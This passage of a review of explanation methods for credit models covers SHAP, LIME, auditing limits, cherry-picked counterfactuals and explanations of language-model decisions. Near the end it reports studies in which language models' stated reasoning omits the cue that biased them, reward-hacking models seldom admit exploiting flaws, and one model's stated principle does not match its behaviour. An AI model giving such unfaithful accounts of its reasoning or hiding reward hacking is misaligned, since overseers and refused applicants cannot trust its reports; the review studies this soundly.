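The factor $d^2$ makes the guarantee weak for large models. With 30 inputs and an average SHAP value of 0.001, the bound on the mean squared difference is 0.9, which is no help because a constant prediction of one half always achieves 0.25 or less. To guarantee 0.01, the average would have to be below about 0.000011. The guarantee also applies to the shuffled population, and real applicants may be a small part of it. A small average on shuffled data is therefore reasonable evidence that the input matters little, but it seldom proves a useful numerical bound. Bhattacharjee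 and colleagues say that there are better ways to select inputs and that their aim was to make a widespread practice sound.

### What an outsider can check

All of this assumes that the provider computes explanations honestly, but a provider can make a harmful model's explanations look harmless. Could an outsider, such as a consumer group that has collected letters from many applicants, tell whether the explanations are true?

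Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor who receives a random sample of cases, along with the model's decision and the explanation given for each. The auditor cannot choose the cases or query the model again. In their framework, an explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule meant to match the model there. An example is "everyone who has missed a payment is refused," where the region covers half of all applicants. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the explanations fail, meaning that the rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of its region.

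To check a rule, the auditor needs to see what happened to other people in the region where it applies. If the region is small, the auditor may see no one else in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove matching bounds on the number of cases needed. Any auditing procedure fails at least a third of the time on some model and set of explanations, unless it has a number of cases roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region. They also give a procedure that succeeds with about that many cases. If the regions are half as large, the auditor needs about twice as much data.

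The size of the regions depends on the method and the data. The loan model's anchor covers half of all applicants, and a few dozen letters would quickly expose a false one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be auditable on tables with few columns. With many inputs, the regions can shrink drastically. The two researchers construct a population on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with a model that gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 30 inputs, that limit is about one case in 69 trillion. The example shows that a model with a simple description can force explanations to be this narrow, but the spheres are artificial, and the calculation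 does not show that a credit model's explanations are as narrow.

The framework does not cover SHAP, because a list of SHAP values does not specify a region or a rule that could be tested there. Falling outside the framework does not make SHAP explanations easier to test. Passing the audit would not make an explanation trustworthy either, since a rule can match the model closely and still mislead in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users who have only decisions and explanations can never guarantee trust, and that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor who can choose which cases to submit can place them inside the region, so she is no longer limited by the shortage of natural cases.

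Counterfactuals raise a different problem, because a selection of them can mislead even when each one is true. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a rejected woman who is correctly told that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have been accepted as a man. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best available by the provider's actual criterion, such as changing the fewest inputs, and they examine how much cherry-picking an auditor could detect at three levels of access.

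With the provider's full code, settings and stated criterion, the auditor can rerun the procedure and compare the results with the provider's explanations. Whether this reveals a discrepancy depends on the criterion and the number of cases. Hinns and colleagues used a census dataset, a random forest and a common counterfactual generator to simulate a provider who avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. Ten cases were enough to reveal the discrepancy when the stated criterion was distance from the original case, but not when it was the number of changed inputs, because the selected explanations tied with the best ones. By the second criterion, the auditor would have found eight discrepancies among 100 cases.

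The generator searches at random and returns the first counterfactual that works, so a different random seed gives a different explanation. Hinns and colleagues made 100 paired comparisons between runs that could change any input and runs that could not change the sensitive ones, each averaged over 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run changed fewer inputs on average and so looked better by the usual measure of quality. An auditor with only partial access who sees somewhat unusual averages therefore cannot tell whether the provider selected the explanations or the averages reflect ordinary variation between seeds.

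Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor who has only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking if nothing limits the possible models, methods or criteria. In general, one better counterfactual that the provider left out is enough to prove selection, but ruling it out requires checking all the alternatives. Even a perfect rerun proves only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation, since the provider may still have tried other procedures and discarded the results. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust rules fixed beforehand, such as seeds declared in advance and a shared standard for counterfactuals in banking, more than inspection afterwards.

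Knowing that the model is simple helps here too, because a linear formula cannot produce some sets of explanations. Hinns and colleagues imagine a rule under which an income above €50,000 counts in favour of one sex and against the other. No linear formula could behave like that, so counterfactuals that revealed the pattern would disprove a provider's claim to use one.

### Do the proofs apply to real models?

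An obvious objection to these theorems is that nobody trains models like the ones in the proofs. On this view, a bank's model does not follow a sensible pattern for everyone and then change direction in a tiny region around one applicant. Training tends to favour regular patterns, developers limit the depth of their trees, and a model full of arbitrary jumps would probably predict badly on new customers.

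This reply has considerable merit, but it misinterprets the class of models $\mathcal F$. In the framework of Günther and colleagues, $\mathcal F$ describes what the recipient knows. The lender's model may be well behaved, but that doesn't help an applicant who has no way of knowing it. The reply is therefore an argument for telling her so, with a stated limit that somebody has verified. Some of the difficulties also arise with ordinary models. The record-only model has four scores and decides by one simple rule, and a lender could easily deploy it.

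A formal limit on a model's complexity is also easy to obtain, but it may be of little practical use. Credit models are often sums of many small trees. A sum of 500 trees of depth six can be rewritten as a single tree of depth at most 3,000, so the positive theorem for trees of known depth applies and SHAP counts as informative. But the proof requires a sample with more people than the tree can have leaves, and this tree can have up to $2^{3000}$, a number with 904 digits. A smaller sample might be enough, but nothing has been proved about one. Günther and colleagues see how much information an explanation carries as the next question for research.

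How regular trained models are is an empirical question, and the available evidence is mixed. Günther and colleagues note that image-recognition researchers have often found the gradients of ordinary networks noisy and impossible to interpret, while those of networks trained to resist small disturbances are frequently readable. This fits their theorem about slowly changing slopes. It suggests that some models in use are regular enough for their explanations to be informative and others are not, and an applicant cannot tell from the explanation which kind she is dealing with.

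The proofs show that an inference can fail, but because none of them assigns probabilities to models, they cannot show how often it fails for the models that lenders actually train. If nine out of ten such models that fitted the applicant's explanation also refused her brother, she would be right to expect his refusal, and no theorem here contradicts that. That figure would have to come from measured error rates. Until someone supplies them, an explanation of a complex model is best treated as a lead to follow up. Günther and colleagues say much the same about its use in exploring data and debugging code, where a wrong lead does little harm. The inventors of LIME could check the word "Posting" against the newsgroup classifier's training data, but a refused applicant does not have the lender's data and would have to act on the explanation without that check.

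## Tests where the right explanation is known

To measure how often explanations are wrong, researchers need cases where they already know the right explanation. They construct these cases because nobody can read an ordinary black box to check an explanation against it.

The most direct way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, as if the model were opaque. "Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, did this with trees and regressions that used at most ten words to classify any review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. Researchers can also write a formula, generate artificial data from it, train a model on the data and check whether the explanation recovers the formula. Another option is to plant a flaw, for example by adding a hospital's tag to all the X-rays of one age group. The model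 then learns to rely on the tag, and a good explanation should reveal that reliance.

Knowing the model does not always determine the right explanation. In the two-input loan model, the effect of a clean record depends on income, so it has no single correct score. Linear formulas don't have this problem because each input has one coefficient that applies to everyone.

Even a linear formula can have more than one correct explanation. Suppose a score rises by 2 points for every £1,000 of income. The common version of SHAP multiplies those 2 points by the difference, in thousands of pounds, between the applicant's income and the average. It gives +10 to someone £5,000 above the average, −10 to someone £5,000 below it, and zero to someone exactly on it. These are all correct SHAP values, but a test that checks for the coefficient's positive sign would count the −10 as an error.

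### The Bank of England staff experiment

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, of the Bank of England's model review staff, published *Explainability in machine learning* on the Bank's staff blog, where posts do not necessarily reflect the Bank's views. For their test, they generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The inputs were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, but some were stronger. Cickovic and Serafino consider this pattern typical of credit-risk and economic data.

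On each dataset, they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model (which adds up the predictions of many small trees) and a neural network. They then ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, and compared each ranking with the one implied by the weights in the formula. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones, and negative when one order tends to reverse the other. They repeated this 500 times and reported the agreement for the top ten inputs.

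With independent inputs, agreement stayed close to 1 for all four methods. With correlated inputs, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and results varied much more between runs, with some below zero. In many runs, one of the formula's three most important inputs fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no weight often rose to the top. This variation matters as much as the medians because a lender has one dataset, not 500, and cannot tell whether its own ranking is accurate.

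Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods are unreliable under realistic conditions, but their design does not show where the errors arose. The ranking they treat as correct comes from the formula that generated the data, while an explanation method has access only to the fitted model. A wrong ranking could mean either that the method misdescribed the model or that it accurately described a model that had learned something other than the formula.

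Correlated inputs make such models easy to produce. Suppose income alone determines how well people repay, and the true score rises by 10 points for each standard deviation of income. The lender's data also include bank balances, which have a correlation of 0.9 with income. A model that gives 5 points for each standard deviation of income and 5 for each standard deviation of the balance would predict almost as well, since the variance of its errors is only 5% of the variance of the true scores. An accurate explanation of this model would rank the two inputs equally. The Bank staff's test would count that as a mistake, because the balance has no weight in the formula for the true score.

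Comparing the explanations with the fitted models would separate the two sources of error. This is easy for the linear regression because its coefficients can be read directly. If its inputs all have the same distribution, partial dependence, permutation importance and the common version of SHAP all rank them by the size of those coefficients, however correlated the inputs are. Apart from sampling error, a wrong ranking would therefore mean the regression had learned the wrong coefficients.

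The experiment thus tests the whole chain from data to explanation. An analyst who uses SHAP to learn what makes borrowers default relies on that whole chain and should take the results as a serious warning. A refused applicant wants to know what the lender's model did with her file, and the experiment does not measure how often explanations get that wrong.

### True to the data or true to the model

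*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether a model correctly describes the data from whether an explanation correctly describes the model. An explanation is true to the model if it shows how the model uses its inputs, and true to the data if it shows how those inputs relate to the outcome in the world.

In the example with income and bank balances, giving the two inputs equal credit is true to the model but misleading about the world. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the lender's model uses only income, at 10 points per standard deviation, and an applicant is one standard deviation above average in both income and balance. She scores 10 points above average. If SHAP fills gaps from the whole population, it gives her +10 for income and zero for her balance. If it fills them from people who share her known values, it gives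 +5.5 for income and +4.5 for her balance. Her balance gets credit because someone who knew only her balance would expect her to have a high income, and so a score 9 points above average.

The appropriate version depends on the question. A regulator who suspects that other inputs stand in for race might want the version that credits correlated inputs, because it can give race a non-zero value even when the model never receives race as an input. But if a lender relied on that value to tell an applicant that the model had used her race, the statement would be false.

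Cickovic and Serafino mention this version, called conditional SHAP, as one way to relax the assumption that inputs are independent. They consider it impractical for routine use because it requires estimating how all the inputs vary together. In the example, it would also move the explanation further from the kind of answer they treat as correct, since the balance has zero weight in the formula.

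People often mistake an explanation of a model for an explanation of the data. Ragodos and colleagues found 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, 109 of them in leading journals, and 42% of the 150 drew conclusions about the data. To test whether such conclusions are reliable, they simulated data from linear formulas. SHAP and LIME typically failed to match the true effects, sometimes even in sign, although the inputs were independent and the models predicted well.

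This seems to contradict the near-perfect agreement that Cickovic and Serafino found with independent inputs. The results probably differ because one person's SHAP value depends on her distance from the average, as in the income example, while averaging the absolute values over many people recovers the relative sizes of the coefficients. Ragodos and colleagues got better results by dividing each SHAP value by the person's distance from the average. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses about the data, and other methods to test them.

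### Planted flaws

Researchers who plant a flaw in the training data can confirm that the model relies on it before they try to explain the model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three kinds of cue in training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate age groups. They then added the tag to X-rays from other age groups, and counted the network as flawed if it moved more than 85% of these into the tagged group. They counted a network as sound if it moved fewer than 10%, whichever cue they tried.

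The explanation methods in this study need access to a network's internals, so the results apply to SHAP and LIME only by analogy. Four of the methods use gradients to map the pixels that matter. A fifth measures how much the network depends on a concept the user specifies, and a sixth ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

The maps showed the tag fairly well when the researchers knew about it and chose tagged images. For the hand X-rays, the maps' average similarity to an ideal map of the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. Maps for the sound network, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so a map that highlights the tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. The concept method was less prone to false alarms, but it can only test for concepts that somebody has specified. Neither method reliably revealed the blurred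 background.

Someone who does not suspect the tag may look only at untagged images. The flawed and sound networks' maps of these images differed, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four gradient methods. But a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag, and a hospital that has bought one network has no sound version to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who had not been warned about possible cues gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation in the trial. The explanations made these participants more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating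 of 2, had been warned and used the concept method.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which builds on this work, argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be able to reveal cues that nobody suspects. This happened with the newsgroup classifier in the original LIME paper. LIME's inventors didn't need to suspect the word "Posting" in advance, because it appeared in ordinary posts and LIME listed it by name. But a blurred background has no name in a list of inputs, and an explanation of a typical case will not show a cue that occurs only in unusual ones.

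### When explanations of the same decision disagree

Even when the right explanation is unknown, researchers can check whether explanations of the same decision agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

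The methods agreed less about the news articles than about the defendants and loan applicants. When two methods each listed the 11 most important words, usually fewer than one word in ten appeared in the same position on both lists. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked image patches similarly (correlation 0.90). The gradient methods, which ranked individual pixels, disagreed strongly, with a correlation of 0.001 for one pair. Krishna and colleagues found signs that disagreement increased with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model.

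LIME and SHAP can both be correct and still rank the inputs differently, because LIME estimates how the output changes near a case, while SHAP compares the case with an average. But a lender can then pick whichever explanation it prefers. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they would choose between conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

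Repeated runs of one method are a stricter test, because they are supposed to estimate the same numbers. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each decision five times with the same model. Each time, they filled in the missing inputs from a new random sample of 100 people, a sample size commonly used in SHAP's official tutorials. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers, the most important input differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. It was not the same across all five runs for 67.7% of the borrowers. For a network of the same type trained on the smaller German Credit dataset, it differed between two runs in 4.4% of comparisons.

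The SHAP values changed little between runs. The order probably changed because several inputs had similar values, so a small sampling error was enough to put a different one on top. A reviewer who sees all the values may notice that they are close, but an applicant whose letter names only the top three inputs cannot. The problem also affected decisions that were not borderline. The model gave one applicant in the German data a 94% probability of being a bad risk, and two runs listed completely different inputs as the top three.

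On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the sample size from 100 people to 1,600 reduced the share of comparisons in which the top three inputs differed from 49% to 19%. But larger samples take more computing time, and one run with samples of 100 already took about 24 hours on a graphics processor for 9,000 borrowers. A lender whose model is built from decision trees can avoid the sampling by using TreeSHAP.

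Another common remedy replaces the random sample with a summary of the population, made by grouping similar people. Repeated runs then agreed much more closely, but often on different values from those SHAP gives with the full training data. For a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three inputs differed from the full-data result in 89% of cases with the summary and 6% with random samples. Hwang and colleagues point out that the summary changes the population with which SHAP compares the applicant, so these explanations may be correct for that changed population. Either way, agreement between runs is not evidence that an explanation describes what the analyst wanted to know.

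Retraining the model introduces differences that a better explanation method cannot remove. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that across 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds, the order of importance was unstable for 23% of input pairs. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares the overall SHAP rankings of 47 inputs across 190 pairs of retrained models. The average rank correlation was 0.92 for a linear model and 0.76 to 0.79 for tree ensembles.

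The tree ensembles look more stable when only the five most important inputs are compared, because much of their instability was among inputs that hardly mattered. The study measures the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for the two tree ensembles but only 0.38 for a neural network. It averaged 0.44 between different types of model.

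All these explanations may be accurate, since models trained on the same data can rely on different inputs. Two versions of a lender's model could refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and both explanations could be correct. From the reasons she received, she would learn more about the version the lender happened to use than about what lenders in general would want her to change.

### Reasons for refusal in real credit data

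Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested how well explanation tools identify the main reasons for refusing an applicant, as US lenders have to do. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, carried out the study with researchers at Stanford. They used credit-bureau records of American consumers from 2009 to 2017, and models ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. For each of 3,000 refused applicants, five technology companies each named four inputs as reasons for the refusal, and the researchers did the same with their own versions of SHAP and LIME.

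Nobody knew which four inputs were the right ones, so Blattner and colleagues tested what should follow if a tool had chosen well. They looked for other people who closely matched the refused applicant on the four inputs. If those inputs caused the refusal, the model should have refused most of these people too. They also changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how much the predicted risk of default fell. For comparison, they did the same with four random inputs and with inputs closely correlated with the four the tool had chosen.

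The best tools did well on both tests, for simple and complex models. They all used SHAP and named the inputs with the largest positive values, those that had raised the predicted risk the most. Tools that used LIME, or ranked SHAP values by size regardless of sign, did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. A tool that ignores signs can list something in an applicant's favour, such as a stable income, as a reason for refusing her. Some tools did no better than choosing inputs at random.

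The best tools often selected different inputs for the same applicant, especially with complex models, but most differences disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs. For example, one tool might select mortgage payments that were 30 days late, and another might select payments that were 60 days late. Cickovic and Serafino also recommend reporting results for groups of correlated inputs. In the examples with income and bank balances, the SHAP values of the two inputs always add up to 10, whichever model the lender uses and however SHAP fills the gaps. A combined score for the applicant's finances would therefore have been the same every time, but it would not have shown which of the two inputs the model used.

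Explanations that did well on these tests could still give only part of the reason for a refusal. Each input has a small effect in a complex model, so an applicant who treated the four named inputs as a list of things to fix could often change them all and still be refused. Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies to find realistic changes that would lead to approval within a year. For complex models, approval often required many changes or impractically large ones.

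The study found a similar gap between describing disparities across demographic groups and reducing them. Some tools identified inputs that accounted for much of the disparity in a model's predictions. But dropping the few inputs that the companies considered most responsible did not make the model significantly fairer, and it made the predictions significantly less accurate. Automated searches for alternative models, which took fairness into account during training, offered better combinations of fairness and accuracy.

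These results are encouraging for the better SHAP tools, because the tests used real consumers' records and a demanding comparison with correlated inputs. But Blattner and colleagues say they cannot confirm that the named inputs were the most important ones, only that these inputs did better than the alternatives. The models had also not gone through the repeated testing and revision that lenders give their own. And because the data provider had masked the names of some inputs, the study could not test how well a lender would translate the four inputs into the reasons an applicant reads.

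### From test models to a lender's own model

Tests where the right explanation is known always use a different model from the one whose decisions need explaining. Failure on a simple, known model is a good reason to doubt a method on a complicated one, but success is much less reassuring because the complicated model may have properties that the test lacked. For example, in the Bank staff's tests, all four methods ranked inputs almost perfectly when the inputs were independent but did far worse when they were correlated.

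A lender can make the test more realistic by using its own applicants' records, which keep the real correlations between inputs, and generating artificial repayment outcomes from a known formula. It could then train the kind of model it normally uses on this data and count how often the explanations miss inputs that matter in the formula. To separate errors in the explanations from errors in the model, it could repeat the test with a model whose calculations it can read directly. The resulting error rates would be more relevant than any published figure, but they would still describe models trained on artificial outcomes or models simple enough to read. The model that makes the real decisions may have learned patterns that are harder to explain, and the lender has no known correct explanations of that model to compare against.

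## Tests on decisions made by large language models

A lender can also leave the decision to a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The model receives the application as text and returns text, such as a probability of repayment or a decision with reasons. A lender that rents the model through an online interface cannot see its internals and pays for every call. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches still work in principle, since they need only inputs and outputs. In practice, they can need far more calls than a lender can afford, and what it means to remove part of a text is less clear.

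### The cost of explaining every token

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token counts as an input, computing exact SHAP values requires the model's output for every subset of the tokens, and $F$ tokens have $2^F$ subsets. A file of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 subsets, and one of 200 tokens, about a long paragraph, has roughly $1.6\times10^{60}$.

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 50,000 calls to OpenAI's GPT-4o cost more than $100, or about 0.2 cents per call. At that price, exact values would cost about $2,100 for the 20-token file and $3\times10^{57}$ dollars for the 200-token file. Cheaper models barely help, because at a thousandth of the price, the same budget would cover only ten more tokens.

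### Missing words and changing answers

In a table of applicants, SHAP can hide one person's value by substituting values from other applicants, but a single word in a text has no obvious substitute. Deleting "not" from "She has not missed a payment" reverses her record instead of hiding it. *Noiser* (2025) warns that even small changes can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data and make its predictions unstable. Replacing words with padding has a similar problem because, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), models that generate text one token at a time never learn to treat padding as missing information.

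*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) describes a method that replaces words with neutral, grammatically fitting alternatives chosen by a second language model. This keeps the text readable, but the explanation depends on the second model's choices. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even tests of an explanation's fidelity give different results depending on whether the tester masks or replaces words.

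Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file can get different scores on different runs. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that SHAP values may then no longer add up to the correct total. In the two-input loan model, the expected score is 75 when only the stable income is known, and the calculation uses this score once for each input. Suppose a language model returns 75 the first time and 71 the second. The income still gets +20, but the missed payment gets −18 instead of −20, so the values add up to 2 instead of zero.

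Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the correct total and reduces the number of calls for ten inputs from 10,240 to 1,024. But Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing answers can make the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging several answers for each subset better reflects the model's typical behaviour, but takes several times as many calls.

### Grouping, sampling and looking for interactions

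The simplest way to reduce calls to the model is to treat a whole phrase or field as one input. A 200-token application might have only 20 fields, such as income and loan amount, and the analyst can replace a field with another applicant's value without breaking the grammar. However, if one field is a long letter from the applicant, its score will not show which sentence mattered.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used sampling to estimate how much each field influenced a model's answers. They gave four small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, public data on bankruptcies, loan repayments and financial licences. For each loan, their program drew four random orders of the 21 fields and revealed the fields one at a time, asking the model for a probability at each step. It did this five times, each time filling the unrevealed fields with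 values from a different typical case. This took about 440 calls per loan, whereas the exact Shapley formula covers more than two million subsets of fields.

Those savings don't show that the values are accurate. Four orders are a tiny sample, and Hwang and colleagues found that using a few typical cases in place of the whole population can change which inputs rank highest.

Other methods need fewer calls to the model because they assume that only a few combinations of words matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that these combinations are nested, so that if three words matter together, some pairs of them probably matter too. The method hides random sets of words, records the model's outputs, and trains a proxy made of many small decision trees to predict the output based on which words remain. It then extracts the most important words and combinations from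 the trees.

The measure of fidelity was R² on masked copies that the proxy had not seen. The method scored about 15% to 25% higher than a linear formula without interactions, and matched an earlier method, SPEX, with about a tenth of the model calls. SPEX needs about 20,000 calls for a text with 100 inputs. The generative language models in the test had only 8 billion parameters. Random masks also hide about half of the words on average, so a high R² shows that the proxy predicts the model's responses to badly damaged texts. The model may treat complete applications differently.

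A proxy's own errors can also distort the explanation. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by computing exact values for a tree proxy, then adding estimated values for the difference between the proxy and the model. Across 54 datasets, their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX and another leading method, often by orders of magnitude. This correction reliably helps for single inputs, but for combinations it can add more noise than it removes, so they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. They measure error as the distance from the values that the formula defines, so a low error shows that the calculation is accurate, but the result still depends on how the analyst hides words.

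The table shows the cost of explaining one decision if every call costs 0.2 cents. The ProxySPEX figure uses the largest budget in its main tests.

| Method | Inputs | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP | 20 tokens | 1,048,576 | $2,097 |
| Exact SHAP | 200 tokens | $1.6\times10^{60}$ | $3\times10^{57}$ dollars |
| SHAP with four sampled orders | 21 fields | 440 | $0.88 |
| LIME with 1,000 altered copies | any number | 1,000 | $2 |
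| ProxySPEX | 256 words | 16,384 | $33 |

### Explaining a cheaper language model

Liu and colleagues save money by running LIME or SHAP on a small language model and using the result to explain an expensive one. They rely on different language models often responding similarly to similar inputs, which they check in two steps. First, they use both models to explain up to 50 cases on which the models agree. The small model passes if its explanations have, on average, at least 90% of the fidelity of those made directly from the expensive model. Second, for each new case, they use the small model's explanation only if both models give the same answer. Otherwise, they explain the expensive model directly.

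Fidelity here is how often the explanation's simple formula predicts the expensive model's answers on altered copies of the text. Across 12 models, the proxies that passed had over 90% of the fidelity of direct explanations, and the main reported cost saving was 88%. The saving depended on the task. For LIME explanations of GPT-4o, the cost fell by an average factor of 8.7 for sentiment in film reviews and 3.4 for exam questions.

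The 90% threshold is relative to the direct explanation's accuracy, so if a direct explanation predicts 80% of the answers correctly, a proxy explanation needs to predict only 72%. A formula can also score well because the answer rarely changes across the altered copies.

A practical test by Liu and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They added misleading examples to GPT-4o's instructions until its accuracy on film reviews fell below 80%, then removed the examples that the explanations identified as harmful. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with proxy explanations and 94.2% with direct ones, compared with 87.1% after random deletions. The cheaper proxy explanations were almost as good as direct ones for finding bad examples. Using a proxy explanation to tell an applicant why she was refused is harder to justify, because the two models can refuse her for different reasons, and the second check compares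 only their answers.

### The model's own reasons

A language model can also explain its own decision with almost no extra effort, but the explanation is more text from the same model. Outside explanations are based on observing how the output changes with the input, while the reasons a model gives may have no connection with what changes its output.

AlMarri and colleagues asked their four models whether each numerical field would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answers with the direction of the SHAP values. Random guessing would match a third of the time. Agreement ranged from 29% to 57% when the models also had to give a rationale. The models were small and predicted the outcomes only slightly better than chance. They were also asked about the effect of each field in general, not its effect for a particular applicant.

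*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps to predict what it will do with a similar case. The test covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a case, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted that model's answer for another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two fields, once without the explanation and once with it.

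The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy has risen by 9 of the 30 points available. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model. The impossibility proofs leave out this kind of average-case evidence. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also reports better predictions, including by human participants, but the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the second case.

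Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another capable model could have supplied. The remainder is evidence of some self-knowledge, but it does not show that a model's own reasons are better than SHAP or LIME. Those methods test the original model with altered inputs, which the models that supplied the substitutes had not done.

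Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests based on changing the input can misjudge a language model's stated reasons, because its answers vary between runs even when the input stays the same. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect in two models by repeating the questions. Random variation accounted for about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score in one model and a seventh in the other, so most of the shortfall had another cause.

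Stated counterfactuals are easier to check. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked each of ten open models to edit a text just enough to change its own answer, then gave the edited text back to the same model. The share of edits that changed the answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Asking a model to identify its key reasons before editing produced smaller edits that matched human reasons better but changed the answer less often. An explanation can therefore become more convincing while becoming less accurate. A lender could run the same check on a stated counterfactual with one more call to the model, although a successful result would not rule out a smaller change that also works.

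### Can these methods satisfy financial regulators?

In *Position: Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, Guo, Wu and Yiu compare explanation methods for language models with six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the US and the UK, and argue that the methods fall short. Their paper, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes three technical objections: exact SHAP is infeasible for tokens, LIME's rankings vary between runs on the same input, and models' written reasoning leaves out what influenced them. In controlled experiments, only 1 of 426 biased outputs mentioned the feature that had caused the bias. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Guo, Wu and Yiu call for either fundamental advances in interpretability or limits on how financial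 firms use language models.

The objection to SHAP is correct for tokens, but an applicant needs reasons that correspond to fields, such as a missed payment. With sampling, SHAP on fields costs less than a dollar per refusal in the table. LIME's instability is a problem, but more samples can reduce it, and ordinary credit models have similar problems.

The objection to written reasoning is the strongest. Mayne and colleagues reply that tests with planted cues rely on a weakness that is becoming less common in newer models. But their results are compatible with the objection, because an explanation can help with most predictions and still omit the one influence a regulator is looking for. A lender should therefore check a model's stated reasons before copying them into a refusal letter.

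Whether the methods are good enough also depends on which rule applies. US guidance on how banks manage models excludes generative AI, but the rules on refusing credit apply whatever model the lender uses. For credit scoring systems, the reasons given for a refusal must "relate only to those factors actually scored" and must not omit a principal reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) says that people interpret this as a requirement to describe the model accurately. That requirement does not call for exact SHAP values or a score for every token, but it would count against an explanation taken from a cheaper model unless the lender had checked the reasons on the model that made the decision.

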